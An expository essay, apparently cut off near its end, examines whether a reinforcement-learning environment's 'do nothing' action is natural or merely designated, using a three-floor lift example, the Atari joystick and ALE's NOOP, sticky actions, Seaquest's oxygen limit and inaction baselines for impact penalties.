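# Is an environment's do-nothing action natural or conventional?

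## What a do-nothing action is and what could make it natural

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated robot or a grid of squares. Environments like these usually offer a fixed list of actions, and many of the lists include one with a name such as "no-op" (short for "no operation"), "stay" or "wait". Some researchers use this action to measure how much an agent disturbs its surroundings, by comparing what the agent did with what would have followed from the no-op. This assumes that the no-op really does nothing, and it is not obvious what would make that true. The way the environment works may single out one action as the idle one, or somebody may have had to pick an action and label it "do nothing".

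### A lift with three floors

Researchers usually describe an environment as a Markov decision process, or MDP. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) lists its parts as a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each starting state, a reward function and a transition function. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment. The transition function takes a state and an action and gives the next state, or the probability of each possible next state. The reward function gives the points the agent collects for taking an action in a state. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything from the past that is relevant to what comes next.

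Suppose a small program controls a lift that serves three floors. The state is the floor the car is on. At each step the program signals "up", "down" or "hold", and the car moves one floor or stays. Sending "down" at the bottom or "up" at the top leaves the car where it is. The program earns 1 point for every step that ends on floor 3.

A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later points count for less. Each point is multiplied by γ once for every step of delay, so with γ = 0.9 a point one step away is worth 0.9 and a point two steps away is worth 0.81. The value Q(s, a) is the discounted total that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and chooses as well as possible from then on. The best plan from floor 1 is to go up twice and stay at the top. The first step earns nothing and every later step earns 1, so Q(1, up) = 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9. If the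 agent holds for one step first, it receives all of these points one step later, so Q(1, hold) = 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The other entries are calculated in the same way.

| Car stands on | up | down | hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor 1 | to 2, Q = 9 | to 1, Q = 8.1 | to 1, Q = 8.1 |
| Floor 2 | to 3, Q = 10 | to 1, Q = 8.1 | to 2, Q = 9 |
| Floor 3 | to 3, Q = 10 | to 2, Q = 9 | to 3, Q = 10 |

Nearly everyone would pick "hold" as the do-nothing action. Theoretical papers often simply assume that there is one. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) assumes that the action list contains a no-op, written ∅, "for which the agent does nothing". The paper's MDP consists of states, actions, a transition function, a reward function and a discount factor, none of which labels any action as the no-op. The symbol ∅ is an addition that refers to one action in the list, and only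 the English phrase explains what it means. The designated no-op is the action that a designer or researcher names in this way.

Relabelling actions is easily confused with redesignating the do-nothing action. Relabelling renames or renumbers the actions. *Hidden Symmetries and Model Reduction in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) gives the exact condition, a one-to-one renaming of states and actions under which every transition and reward keeps its probability. The best way to act carries over from the old names to the new, and a lift whose actions are renumbered 0, 1 and 2 is still the same lift. Redesignation keeps every action as it is and moves the symbol ∅ to a different one. The lift is again unchanged, but any formula containing ∅ may now give a different number.

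### Natural and conventional

Here, a do-nothing action is natural if someone who knew the dynamics or the device, but not the action names, could pick it out. For example, an engineer given the table above without the headings of its three action columns could still find "hold", because it is the only column in which every floor leads to itself. A do-nothing action is conventional if the designer could have designated another action instead without changing the dynamics.

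*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers, without conferring, and score 1 point if they choose the same one. If the levers are all alike, the players can only guess, and they score 0.1 on average. If a match on one of the levers is worth 0.9 instead, both players can choose that lever and score 0.9 for certain, while guessing among the other nine would score about 0.11 on average. The players can pick out that lever without a label because its payoff differs from the others.

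The same reasoning applies to the lift if we ignore the reward. Turning the shaft upside down, so that floors 1 and 3 trade places, and swapping "up" with "down" leaves every transition in the table unchanged. The engineer with the torn table could therefore never tell from the movements alone which column was "up", but "hold" is unaffected by the swap. Being easy to single out is not enough to make an action a do-nothing action. The property that singles it out must also be something one could reasonably mean by "doing nothing". The 0.9 lever stands out from its neighbours, but nobody would say that pulling it is doing nothing.

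The engineer has to work without the actions' names because names influence judgment. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) had language models play a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and can signal to a partner by switching a light on or leaving it off. The rules don't tie either signal to either animal. In its reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro matched switching the light on ("action") with the cat and leaving it off ("no action") with the dog. Its partner, GPT-5.2, thought the opposite code was natural. When the researchers renamed the signals "red light" and "blue light", the payoffs stayed the same but several models played differently. So a name that seems to fit an action is poor evidence that the action is idle.

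The definitions of "natural" and "conventional" do not exclude each other, although philosophers have long contrasted the two terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Convention* (2007) quotes Nelson Goodman, who contrasted the conventional, as the invented and optional, with the natural and mandatory, and Aristotle, who held that no name is a name naturally. Aristotle's remark is about words, and wolves differed from cows before anyone had a word for either. The symbol ∅ is likewise conventional in every environment, since anyone can move it to another action without changing the dynamics, but the action it marks may still be natural. The lift's "hold" is a natural do-nothing action, whereas marking "up" with ∅ would be mere stipulation.

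People write every part of a simulator, but this still leaves room for something natural, because once the rules are set, what each action does is a fact. Castro's examples from Atari games show how much people choose. One option ends the episode whenever the player loses a life, which changes the dynamics that the agent meets. Two widely used software libraries switch this option on by default, and two others leave it off. Under either setting, the effects of each action are fixed. "The designer chose it" can therefore mean that the designer wrote rules under which some action leaves everything still, or that the designer wrote ∅ beside an action whose effects were already settled. Only the second is a choice of no-op with the dynamics held constant, which is why the definition of "conventional" includes the clause about not changing the dynamics.

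Epic Games' *SpecifyNullAction*, a function in the Unreal Engine's toolkit for learning agents, lets a developer create a null action, and the documentation recommends it when a developer needs an action that does nothing. What the null action does in a running game still depends on the code around it, and it is hardly idle if it blocks another action. In the forum thread *My learning agents won't stop jumping, how do I fix this?*, a developer describes connecting a null action to a switch that stops a character from jumping. The characters never jumped when the null action came before the jump action in the sequence, and they jumped endlessly when the order was reversed.

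### Three tests

If an action's name doesn't prove that it does nothing, we need another test, and three are in use. By the unchanged-state test, an action does nothing if it leaves every state exactly as it was. By the untouched-controls test, it does nothing if it is the input the machine reads when nobody touches the controls, as with the centred joystick of an Atari console. By the switched-off test, it does nothing if its effect is the same as if the agent were off for that step. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) explicitly assume in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that their no-op meets this last condition.

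The unchanged-state test requires only the transition function. Action a passes if, for every state s, the probability of moving from s to s under a is 1. The lift's "down" action fails because it leaves the car in place on floor 1 but not on floor 2. Software can run the check one state at a time. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation, Taxi, a small driving game in the Gymnasium library, marks at each step which actions would change the state. An action marked as ineffective in every state would pass the full test.

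At most one effect can pass the test. Suppose actions a and b both pass. From any state s, the next state after either action is s with certainty, so the two actions have the same transitions everywhere and therefore the same effect.

More than one label may qualify. If the lift's panel had a "wait" button beside "hold", wired to the same circuit, both would. *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies such duplicates and treats actions that lead to the same next state as one. The choice between "wait" and "hold" for the symbol ∅ is arbitrary and makes no difference to how the car moves. It could affect the reward, because a designer can penalize one button and not the other.

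An environment may also have no do-nothing action to select. If the lift had no "hold" action, a car on floor 2 would have to move at every step. A designer could put "hold" back, but that would change the decision problem by letting the car stay on floor 2. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that a modeller may add a default "no-action" entry for moments when the agent has nothing available to do, and that this does not formally change the decision problem. That is because the agent had no choice at those moments to begin with.

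### Clocks and other changes

If the state includes a running clock, no action passes the unchanged-state test. Suppose the lift's state is (x, t), where x is the floor and t is the number of steps since the start. Whatever action the program sends, the next state is (x′, t + 1) for some floor x′, which differs from (x, t) because t + 1 never equals t. Even "hold" fails the test, although the car has not moved.

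Clocks of this kind are common. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) argues that when a task has a time limit, its states must include the time remaining in some form, because the transition function uses it to end the episode. If the agent cannot see the clock, states that differ only in remaining time look the same to it. In the gridworlds of Turner and colleagues, for example, episodes last at most 20 steps and the agent does not observe the count. In a room where nothing else moves, their ∅ therefore passes the test only on what the agent sees, since the full state includes the count.

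One could repair the test by ignoring the clock and comparing only the floors. This is harmless for a step counter, but someone has to decide which parts of the state to ignore, and the transition function does not specify that. The problem is worse when people care about the other changes. *Conservative Agency* mentions the moving hands of a clock as a normal change that an agent should not have to answer for. We would like to say that an idle agent lets such changes happen as they would have without it. The switched-off test is based on this idea, but it requires facts that an MDP does not contain.

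*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) describes an office robot that fetches mail. When no mail is waiting, new mail arrives with probability 0.2 at each step, wherever the robot is. An action's transition matrix, which lists the probability of every next state, includes the effects of outside events like this one as well as those of the action itself. If the robot had a "stay" action, taking it when no mail is waiting would lead to a state with mail waiting one time in five, so "stay" would fail the unchanged-state test even though the robot did nothing.

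Suppose there are two offices. In the first, mail comes by post with probability 0.2 at each step, whatever the robot does. In the second, mail comes only when the robot requests it, and every action, including "stay", sends a request that succeeds with probability 0.2. The two transition functions are identical, but if the robot is switched off, mail keeps coming in the first office and stops in the second. So the MDP alone is not enough to determine whether "stay" matches the robot's absence. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* describes models that have a rule for combining events with actions and that list outside events separately, each with its own probability. That list provides the missing information.

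*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) adds to the MDP a transition matrix, P_∅, for the dynamics when there is no agent. It uses the value of that outcome as the line between helpful and harmful performance. Strictly, P_∅ describes what happens if the agent is never deployed, not if it is absent for one step. If the same matrix also holds for a single step, we can apply the switched-off test by checking whether any action's matrix equals P_∅. "Stay" passes in the first office, but no action passes in the second. In *Conservative Agency*, ∅ is one of the agent's actions, whereas in P_∅ it stands for the agent's absence.

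The untouched-controls test depends instead on how the controls are wired. Suppose two buildings have lifts with the same transition table. In the first, an untouched panel sends the "hold" signal. In the second, it sends "down", because the builders wanted the car to return to the ground floor between passengers. The test selects "hold" in the first building and "down" in the second. Both answers are natural, because an engineer with access to the panel could find them without reading any labels. Many simulators have no panel or stick, so the test can't be applied to them.

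The second building also shows that the tests can give different results for a single machine. If a safety brake clamps the car whenever the control program stops running, the switched-off and unchanged-state tests both select "hold", while the untouched-controls test selects "down". If the brake is replaced with a circuit that repeats the last signal it received, the switched-off test selects nothing. The car then keeps rising if the program stops after "up" and keeps sinking if it stops after "down", and no single action in the list does both.

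## The centred joystick in Atari games

The joystick of the Atari 2600, a home games console from 1977, has an obvious idle position, upright. Four switches sit under the stick, one each for up, down, left and right. Pushing the stick straight closes one switch, and pushing it diagonally closes two. A guide for the console's programmers, hosted on the fan site AtariAge (1993), explains how a game reads the stick's position. Each switch has a binary digit, which is 0 when the switch is closed and 1 when it is open. When nobody touches the stick, all four switches are open and the console reads 1111.

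Four digits allow 16 combinations, but a working stick can produce only nine of them. On each axis, it can close one switch, the other or neither, but never both, which gives 3 × 3 positions. *The Joy of Sticks*, a programming tutorial from AtariAge, says that if up and down appear closed together, someone must have tampered with the hardware. The fire button can be pressed or not in any of the nine positions, so the controller has 9 × 2 = 18 possible inputs.

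These inputs are also the 18 actions of the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues presented in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012). ALE runs the games on an emulator, a program that imitates the console, and lets a learning agent choose one of the 18 inputs at a time. The Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications* list action 0 as NOOP, described as "No operation, do nothing". The number 0 is only a label, and the console represents the same stick position as 1111 in binary, or 15 in decimal.

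NOOP is a natural no-op by the untouched-controls test, because an engineer with the console but no manual could let go of the controller and read off the digits. No researcher chose the idle position to suit an experiment. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues point out in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) that an independent party developed the games, which keeps them free of experimenter's bias.

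The hardware determines what the console reads, but the game's program determines what happens next. The tutorial's sample program, which moves a dot around the screen, checks the four digits in turn on every frame and skips the movement for any switch that is open, so 1111 leaves the dot where it is. A different program could just as easily slide the dot down the screen unless the player holds the stick up, and NOOP would then be like the untouched lift panel that sends "down".

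A game can turn on a latch for the fire button. Once the player presses the button, this circuit keeps it reading as pressed, even after the player releases it, until the program clears the latch. While the latch is on, an untouched controller can therefore give two different readings, depending on whether somebody pressed the button earlier.

"Do nothing" is also ambiguous for a player who is already pushing the stick, because it could mean keeping still or letting go. In practice, ALE's NOOP means letting go. Machado and colleagues give the example of Q\*bert, where the character hops around a pyramid and loses a life by jumping off. An agent can avoid the fall by switching to a no-op before the character lands on the edge, which works only if the no-op ends the earlier push. ALE's documentation, however, seems to suggest keeping still. It describes RIGHT as a movement of the stick and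 FIRE as pressing the button "without updating the joystick position", so on a literal reading a NOOP after RIGHT would leave the stick pushed to the right.

People can also play the games from a keyboard. According to the Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes*, players used to select the no-op by pressing no key, but version 0.10.0 assigned it to the E key. The games themselves did not change.

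### Paddles have no centre

Players of Pong and Breakout originally used a paddle, a controller with a knob that turns. The knob adjusts a resistor, which changes how long a capacitor in the console takes to charge, and the console works out the knob's position from that time. The knob stays wherever the player leaves it, so an untouched paddle has no fixed reading. If the actions are knob positions, the untouched-controls test doesn't identify any of them as the do-nothing action. The lift circuit that repeated its last signal had the same problem.

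ALE nevertheless gives these games the same 18 actions. In the Farama Foundation's description, every action with "right" or "left" in its name turns the wheel a little in that direction. NOOP then means no turn, and since an untouched wheel doesn't turn, the test selects NOOP after all. This depends on describing the actions as turns and not as positions. Castro describes the original software as projecting the paddle onto three possible positions. If that were literally how it worked, NOOP would presumably move the paddle to the middle of its range instead of leaving it where it is. The release notes support describing the actions as turns, because they mention a "paddle strength" that sets how far an action moves the paddle left or right.

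After version 0.10.0 introduced this strength setting, a missing function made it default to 0 instead of 1 for people who called ALE's C++ code directly. At strength 0, LEFT and RIGHT were presumably unintended no-ops that left the paddle where it was. Version 0.10.2 corrected the default to 1.

### Other actions with no effect

Many games ignore some of the stick's positions. Castro explains that in Phoenix, a shooting game, the only valid moves are left, right, down and fire. Pushing the stick down and left has the same effect as pushing it left. Pushing it up has the same effect as leaving it centred, so UP and NOOP are duplicate actions, like the lift's "wait" and "hold" buttons.

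ALE can give the agent a minimal action set without the duplicates. Phoenix has four distinct stick effects, each with or without the fire button, so its minimal set has 8 actions instead of 18. In Breakout, up and down do not turn the wheel, so UP and DOWN both duplicate NOOP. The Farama Foundation's *Environments*, a page of the same documentation, explains that most games by default exclude actions that have no effect. The software keeps NOOP as the representative of its group, although this rule, taken literally, would exclude it too.

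Removing duplicate actions doesn't change what an agent can do in the game, but it changes how likely the agent is to do each thing when it acts at random, as most learning agents sometimes do. These probabilities are easy to calculate for Phoenix because the full list includes each of the nine stick positions twice, once with the button and once without.

| Effect of the stick in Phoenix | Positions that have it | Chance with 18 actions | Chance with 8 actions |
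|---|---|---|---|
| Left | left, up-left, down-left | 33% | 25% |
| Right | right, up-right, down-right | 33% | 25% |
| Down | down | 11% | 25% |
| None | centre, up | 22% | 25% |

A randomly acting agent moves down less than half as often with the full action set as with the minimal one. This may partly explain why Castro found that the choice of action set can greatly change the scores of DQN, a learning method based on a deep neural network.

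Some actions duplicate others only temporarily. In Beam Rider, pressing fire does nothing while an earlier shot is still in play, and pushing the stick down never does anything. Bellemare and colleagues used such duplicates to speed up a planning program that tries out actions in the emulator. When several actions from the same starting point lead to the same emulator state, the program follows up only one of them.

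Here, an action "does nothing" if it has the same effect as leaving the stick centred. The enemies in Beam Rider keep moving whatever the player does, so no action passes the unchanged-state test, but several have the same effect as NOOP. Comparing effects sorts the actions into groups but doesn't identify the idle group. Symmetry was enough to identify "hold" as the lift's idle action, but in Phoenix swapping left and right leaves two groups unaffected, the one with the centred stick and the one with "down". We can identify the idle group from the controller, because only that group contains the position the stick takes when nobody touches it.

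NOOP can also pass the unchanged-state test in one part of a game and fail it in another. The Farama Foundation lists eight games, including Breakout, that do not begin until the player does something. In Breakout, nothing visibly changes under NOOP until the player presses fire. The screen stays the same, the player scores no points and the episode does not end. After the serve, the ball moves even under NOOP, and the player can lose a life by not moving the paddle.

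Doing nothing can be the best available strategy. When Bellemare and colleagues tested learning agents in 2012, a policy of taking no action scored highest in Tennis, Double Dunk and Journey Escape, because an agent that refuses to play loses no points. In Tennis an agent can put off serving indefinitely, which is one reason ALE can end an episode after a set number of frames.

### How far the stick may move and still be centred

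A real stick closes its switches only after it has moved a distance set by the hardware. In 2024 Farebrother and Castro added continuous actions to ALE in a version called CALE, which lets researchers set this distance. The agent gives a radius r between 0 and 1 for how far to push the stick, an angle θ for the direction, and a third number for the fire button. The software converts the first two into a horizontal position x = r cos θ and a vertical position y = r sin θ, then compares both with a threshold τ. The stick counts as pushed right if x is above τ and left if x is below −τ. The same rule applied to y gives up and down. The stick is centred if both x and y lie between −τ and τ.

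The possible stick positions form a disc of radius 1, and those that count as centred form a square with sides of length 2τ in the middle. The square fits inside the disc up to τ = 1/√2, or about 0.71, and its share of the disc's area is then 4τ²/π, which is 1.3% at τ = 0.1 and 31.8% at τ = 0.5. For larger τ, the corners of the square extend outside the disc and the formula gives too high a share. At τ = 0.9 it gives 103%, but the part of the square inside the disc covers 92.5% of the disc.

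An agent that acts at random does not necessarily choose NOOP this often. If it picks r and θ uniformly, its choices are denser near the centre, because small radii are as likely as large ones but cover less area. In a given direction, the stick stays centred up to a radius of τ divided by the larger of |cos θ| and |sin θ|. This radius averages about 1.12τ over all directions, as long as the central square fits inside the stick's circular range. The agent would therefore leave the stick centred 11% of the time at τ = 0.1 and 56% of the time at τ = 0.5.

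An upright stick counts as centred at any of these thresholds, so it is still a natural no-op, but someone has to decide where the idle region ends. Pushing the stick 0.4 of the way to the right does nothing at τ = 0.5 and moves the player right at τ = 0.1. Changing τ changes the transition function itself, so it is not redesignation.

A programming error can make an upright stick register as a movement. The code for continuous actions in the Farama Foundation's notes for version 0.10.0 compares x with τ where it should use −τ. At τ = 0.5, an upright stick has x = 0, which is less than 0.5, so the code counts it as pushed left. The same mistake with y makes it count as pushed down too. Under this code, the stick is centred only when x and y both equal τ. An agent that sent three zeros, expecting to do nothing, would have moved down and left. The developers reported a fix to the mapping of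 both axes in version 0.12.0, released on 29 May 2026.

### Games that wait and games that run on

On the console, letting go of the stick has the same effect as walking away. In both cases the console reads 1111 and the game carries on. In ALE, sending NOOP is different from sending no action. NOOP makes the emulator calculate the next frame with the stick centred. If no action arrives, the emulator waits, and a ball in flight stops moving.

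The planning programs that Bellemare and colleagues tested took around 15 seconds to choose each action, and each action covered a twelfth of a second of play. A five-minute game requires 3,600 choices, so it would have taken about 15 hours. A real console would have run for 900 frames during each 15-second wait, with nobody at the stick.

This makes the switched-off test hard to apply to ALE. If the agent is off, the emulator produces no next state to compare with the result of NOOP. We could suppose that the game kept running while the agent was off, but then someone must decide what input the game receives, because the emulator lacks the wiring that determines it on the console.

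Researchers who study agents in environments that do not wait have had to answer it themselves. *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference* (2024) calls it unrealistic to assume that the environment pauses while the agent chooses. It proposes a preset default behaviour for moments when no action is ready. The default is a rule β, where β(a|s) is the probability of applying action a in state s. Without an action from the agent, the probability of moving from s to s′ is

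p^β(s′|s) = Σₐ p(s′|s, a) β(a|s).

The transition probability p^β is an average over actions, weighted by how often the default policy β picks each one. If β always picks NOOP, a missing action has exactly the effect of NOOP. If β picks LEFT and RIGHT equally often, Breakout's paddle jitters whenever the agent is late. For a single step, p^β plays the same role as Marklund and colleagues' matrix P_∅, which describes the environment without the agent. But the designer sets β in advance, so in this kind of simulator the switched-off test selects NOOP only if the designer has already made it the default.

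*Finding the Time to Think* (2026) uses a similar arrangement. The environment advances one frame at fixed intervals and applies whatever action the agent has submitted by then. If there is none, it applies the environment's fallback, which is "typically a no-op" but can be something else. Suppose an agent in Breakout has just moved left and then thinks for 30 frames, which is half a second at normal speed. If the fallback is NOOP, the paddle stands still. If the fallback repeats the last action, the paddle keeps sliding left until the agent has decided or the paddle reaches the wall. The best length of time to think can therefore depend on which fallback the designer chose.

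Another approach is to have an action ready nearly all the time. *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2025) runs the layers of a neural network in parallel, so that the network can start on a new frame before it finishes the previous ones. The network then produces actions more often, so the agent would rarely need the fallback, but each action is based on an old observation. With N layers each taking time δ, the agent acts on what it saw Nδ earlier. If five layers took one frame each, the action for frame 100 would depend on frame 95.

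In *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026), a robot moves a real Atari joystick while a camera films the game on a screen. When a person lets go of a joystick, it returns to the centre by itself. A robot that keeps hold of the stick has to move a motor to centre it, so the no-op requires a movement. If the robot's motors lock in place when the power fails during a push to the right, the right switch stays closed. The game would then receive RIGHT from a robot that is switched off, although the untouched-controls test would still select the centred stick.

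### What common settings do to a chosen NOOP

Most experiments with Atari games add settings that affect how the agent's choices are applied in the game. One of these, frame skipping, repeats each chosen action for several frames, four by default. At 60 frames per second, an agent that chooses NOOP lets go of the stick for a fifteenth of a second and can't respond to anything during that time.

Almost all of the console's games are deterministic, so an agent can score well by memorizing a sequence of actions and ignoring the screen. To prevent this, Machado and colleagues introduced sticky actions, which make ALE repeat the previously executed action instead of carrying out the new one, with a probability of 0.25 by default. They tested the change on the Brute, an algorithm that searches for a good sequence and replays it. The Brute's average score in Asterix fell from 6,909 to 308, while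 DQN's fell only from 3,501 to 3,123.

The draw takes place on every frame, including the skipped ones, until the new action gets through. If an agent switches from RIGHT to NOOP with a frame skip of four, the stick is still pushed right on the first frame with probability 0.25, on the first two with probability 0.25², and on all four with probability 0.25⁴, or 1 in 256. On average the old push continues for a third of a frame, so the no-op usually saves the character in Q\*bert if the agent chooses it early enough. The Farama Foundation says 0.25 was the highest value at which human testers noticed no delay.

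With sticky actions, NOOP can have a different effect after RIGHT than after NOOP, even if the game is in the same situation both times. A state that contains everything relevant to the next step must therefore include a record of the last action the emulator carried out. Even in a frozen game, this record, which the player never sees, changes when the emulator carries out NOOP after RIGHT, so NOOP fails the unchanged-state test.

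Random no-op starts use NOOP for a different purpose, which is to vary the situation in which episodes begin. Before the agent takes over, the software sends a random number of no-ops, usually between 0 and 30. Castro traces the practice to the 2015 paper that introduced DQN. This range gives each game at most 31 starting points, and the game is as deterministic as before once the agent takes over, so methods like the Brute still do well.

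The software that prepares Atari games for Gymnasium needs a NOOP in the action list to perform random no-op starts. It used to always check for one. Since version 1.2.0, according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes*, it checks only if the researcher has asked for these starts.

The method relies on the game changing while the stick is centred. If NOOP left every state unchanged, all 31 starting points would be the same. This is nearly the case in Freeway, where Machado and colleagues note that initial no-ops have no effect. In Breakout, the screen stays frozen until the first serve, however many no-ops the software sends.

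## Seaquest and other games where waiting is fatal

In Seaquest, an underwater Atari game, the player steers a submarine, picks up divers and shoots at sharks and enemy submarines. A centred joystick means NOOP, as in any other Atari game, but a submarine that stays down too long runs out of oxygen and explodes. The Farama Foundation's *Seaquest*, the game's page in the ALE documentation, lists all 18 actions. It describes the oxygen as falling at a constant rate during the game, which suggests that an idle submarine always explodes eventually.

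JAXAtari, a rewrite of Atari games in Python, has more forgiving rules. Its timings may differ from the original cartridge's, but its code is readable enough to work out frame by frame what happens to an idle submarine.

### An idle submarine

The game begins with the submarine at the surface and its oxygen tank empty. The tank holds 64 units and gains one every two frames, so it takes about two seconds to fill at 60 frames per second. While it fills, the program replaces whatever action the player sends with NOOP, so all 18 actions have the same effect.

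This also affects random no-op starts. *First return, then explore* (2020) explains that these work in many games because enemies and items move while the agent waits. In this version of Seaquest, 30 frames of NOOP add no variation, because the submarine cannot move during those frames whatever the action, and no enemies appear until the tank is full.

Once the tank is full, the submarine can dive. The code gives its position in pixels from the top of the screen, with the surface at 46 and the lowest point at 141. Under NOOP the submarine stays at its current depth, which determines what happens to the oxygen.

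| Position | Oxygen | Result of sending only NOOP |
|---|---|---|
| 46, with a full tank | stays full | the submarine floats at the surface |
| 47 to 52 | stays the same | the submarine hangs just below the surface |
| 53 to 141 | falls by one unit every 32 frames | the submarine explodes when the tank is empty, if nothing hits it first |

A full oxygen tank should last 64 × 32 = 2,048 frames, or 34 seconds. The program's frame counter uses an extra unit of oxygen each time it restarts, which shortens this to about 33 seconds. At depths between 53 and 56, the submarine is too high for the sharks and enemy submarines below to touch it. Early in the game, an idle submarine at that depth therefore dies only from lack of oxygen.

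When a player waits underwater until the oxygen runs out, they lose a life and one of the divers on board, if there are any. After a 1.5-second explosion, a new submarine appears at the surface and its tank begins to fill. If the player still sends only NOOP, this submarine stays at the surface, where it uses no oxygen, so the player loses nothing more by waiting.

Surfacing is not always safe either. If the submarine surfaces with six divers, the player earns points for them and for the remaining oxygen. With one to five divers, the tank refills but the player loses a diver. With no divers, surfacing costs a life in JAXAtari's version. A submarine low on oxygen with no diver on board can still survive by rising to between 47 and 52 and stopping there, but it can't refill its tank until it picks up a diver.

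An agent that sends NOOP from the start never leaves the surface, so it never runs out of oxygen and it scores 0. Bellemare and colleagues tested agents that repeat one action for a whole episode and reported the score of the best action in each game. In the original Seaquest this was 160 points, so always sending NOOP can't have scored more. An agent choosing actions at random scored 108, and a human beginner scored 156.

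### When waiting becomes fatal

A single NOOP rarely does any harm. The submarine rises one pixel per frame, so it needs 89 frames and about three units of oxygen to climb from the bottom to position 52, where the oxygen stops falling. With 20 units left, the player can wait at the bottom for roughly nine seconds and still get the submarine to safety, as long as nothing is in the way. If only one unit is left at the bottom, the submarine is lost whatever the player does. The loss becomes unavoidable when a NOOP uses up the last of the spare oxygen, though nothing visible happens at that moment.

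The loss is difficult to learn from because it comes so late. If an agent chooses an action every four frames, a full tank lasts for about 500 choices. With a discount factor of 0.99, a loss 500 choices away counts for 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, of the same loss now. When the tank is full, the eventual loss therefore barely lowers the agent's estimate of the value of diving and staying down.

*Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* (2019) describes a trained agent that never learned to surface for oxygen. The researchers highlighted the parts of the screen that most affected the agent's choices and found no strong response to the oxygen bar, even when the submarine was about to run out. They suggest that the agent may never have connected the shrinking bar with the end of the episode, perhaps because it had explored too little.

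Planning programs have a similar difficulty if they don't look far enough ahead. Bellemare and colleagues tested two planners. One examined every sequence of actions for about the next third of a second and scored 288 in Seaquest. The other looked further ahead along the most promising sequences and scored 5,132. Looking a third of a second ahead is enough to dodge a torpedo, but it doesn't reveal the danger of staying underwater until it is too late to surface.

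*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) deals with the danger by adding a shield, a program that changes the agent's action whenever it would break a safety rule. In Seaquest, the shield enforces two rules. The submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out, and it must not surface while it has enough oxygen but no divers. The submarine's depth, remaining oxygen and number of divers on board determine when the first rule requires it to go up. NOOP is then one of the actions the shield must replace.

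### Natural, harmless and state-preserving

Seaquest's oxygen limit doesn't make NOOP less natural, because an untouched joystick sends the same input at the surface and at the bottom. The untouched-controls test identifies that input without establishing whether it is safe.

Being natural is easy to confuse with two other properties, being harmless and preserving the state. An action is harmless in a given situation if the agent can keep repeating it without a serious loss, such as losing a life. An action preserves the state if the next state is the same as the current one. The unchanged-state test requires this in every state.

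| Action and situation | Sent by untouched controls? | Harmless? | Preserves the state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOOP in Breakout before the first serve | yes | yes | yes, as far as the player can see |
| NOOP in Seaquest at the surface, early in the game | yes | yes | no, because sharks keep swimming |
| NOOP in Seaquest at the bottom | yes | no | no |
| "Hold" in a lift whose untouched panel sends "down" | no | yes | yes |

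An action can also preserve the state but do harm through the reward. Suppose the owner of the lift deducts 1 point from its program's score for every step the car spends on floor 1. Choosing "hold" there would leave the car where it was, but the program would lose a point each time.

If the losses come out of a stock that is part of the state, the state changes too. For example, an agent might run a shop with $300 in the bank and pay $10 a day in rent. If it sells nothing, the money runs out after 30 days. The rent is due whether the agent is idle or switched off, so "do nothing today" passes the switched-off test on each of those days. The test correctly identifies what would happen without the agent, but in this shop that outcome is bad.

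River Raid, another Atari game, has a draining resource but no safe place to wait. *JAXtari* (2026), a paper on a faster and more easily modified version of ALE, describes the player steering a jet along a river while its fuel runs down. The jet refuels by flying over fuel depots and crashes if it hits the riverbank or an enemy object. With the stick centred, it flies straight ahead, so the player loses the jet unless the river is straight and clear, with fuel depots on the jet's path.

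In the dungeon game NetHack, running out of food is fatal, as running out of oxygen is in Seaquest. But NetHack is turn-based, so if nobody touches the keyboard, no turn passes and the character gets no hungrier. Waiting inside the game requires a command that uses up a turn, and a character who only waits will eventually starve. An agent's designer would probably choose this command, rather than the absence of any input, as ∅.

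### The car on the highway

A no-op can be natural without being harmless, which matters when researchers use it as a standard of safety. An impact penalty lowers an agent's reward when it changes the environment relative to a baseline, often the state that would follow from the no-op, ∅. If that baseline is a disaster, the agent loses reward for preventing it.

In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) argue that inaction is not always a safe baseline. They want the baseline to represent a policy (a rule for choosing actions) under which the system harms neither its surroundings nor itself. Doing nothing will often meet this standard for a cleaning robot, but an agent driving on a highway would probably crash if it did nothing.

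A car can crash quickly. At 30 metres per second, a car pointing one degree away from the direction of its lane drifts about half a metre sideways every second, so with one metre to spare it leaves the lane in about two seconds. "Doing nothing" might mean letting go of the wheel or holding it still, but either could take the car off the road at the next bend.

Researchers commonly use one of two inaction baselines. The first assumes that the agent has done nothing since the episode began. The second, the stepwise baseline, assumes at every step that the agent does nothing from the latest state onward. Lindner and colleagues consider the highway a particular problem for the stepwise baseline, because the car is already moving at every step. The first baseline is no safer if the agent takes over from a human driver at full speed.

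In that case, it also matters whether the agent is inactive or was never there. Lindner and colleagues point out that Armstrong and Levinstein defined their 2017 inaction baseline as the state the environment would be in if nobody had ever deployed the agent. Without the agent, the human would presumably still be driving, whereas an agent that takes the wheel and then does nothing leaves the car with no driver. Marklund and colleagues' matrix P_∅, which also describes a world without the agent, would differ from the effect of a no-op for the same reason.

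### Turner's reply

Turner, the first author of *Conservative Agency*, accepts that a stepwise comparison can penalize a driving agent at every step for not crashing. But Turner thinks the fault lies in the policy that the comparison assumes during inaction, not in comparing step by step.

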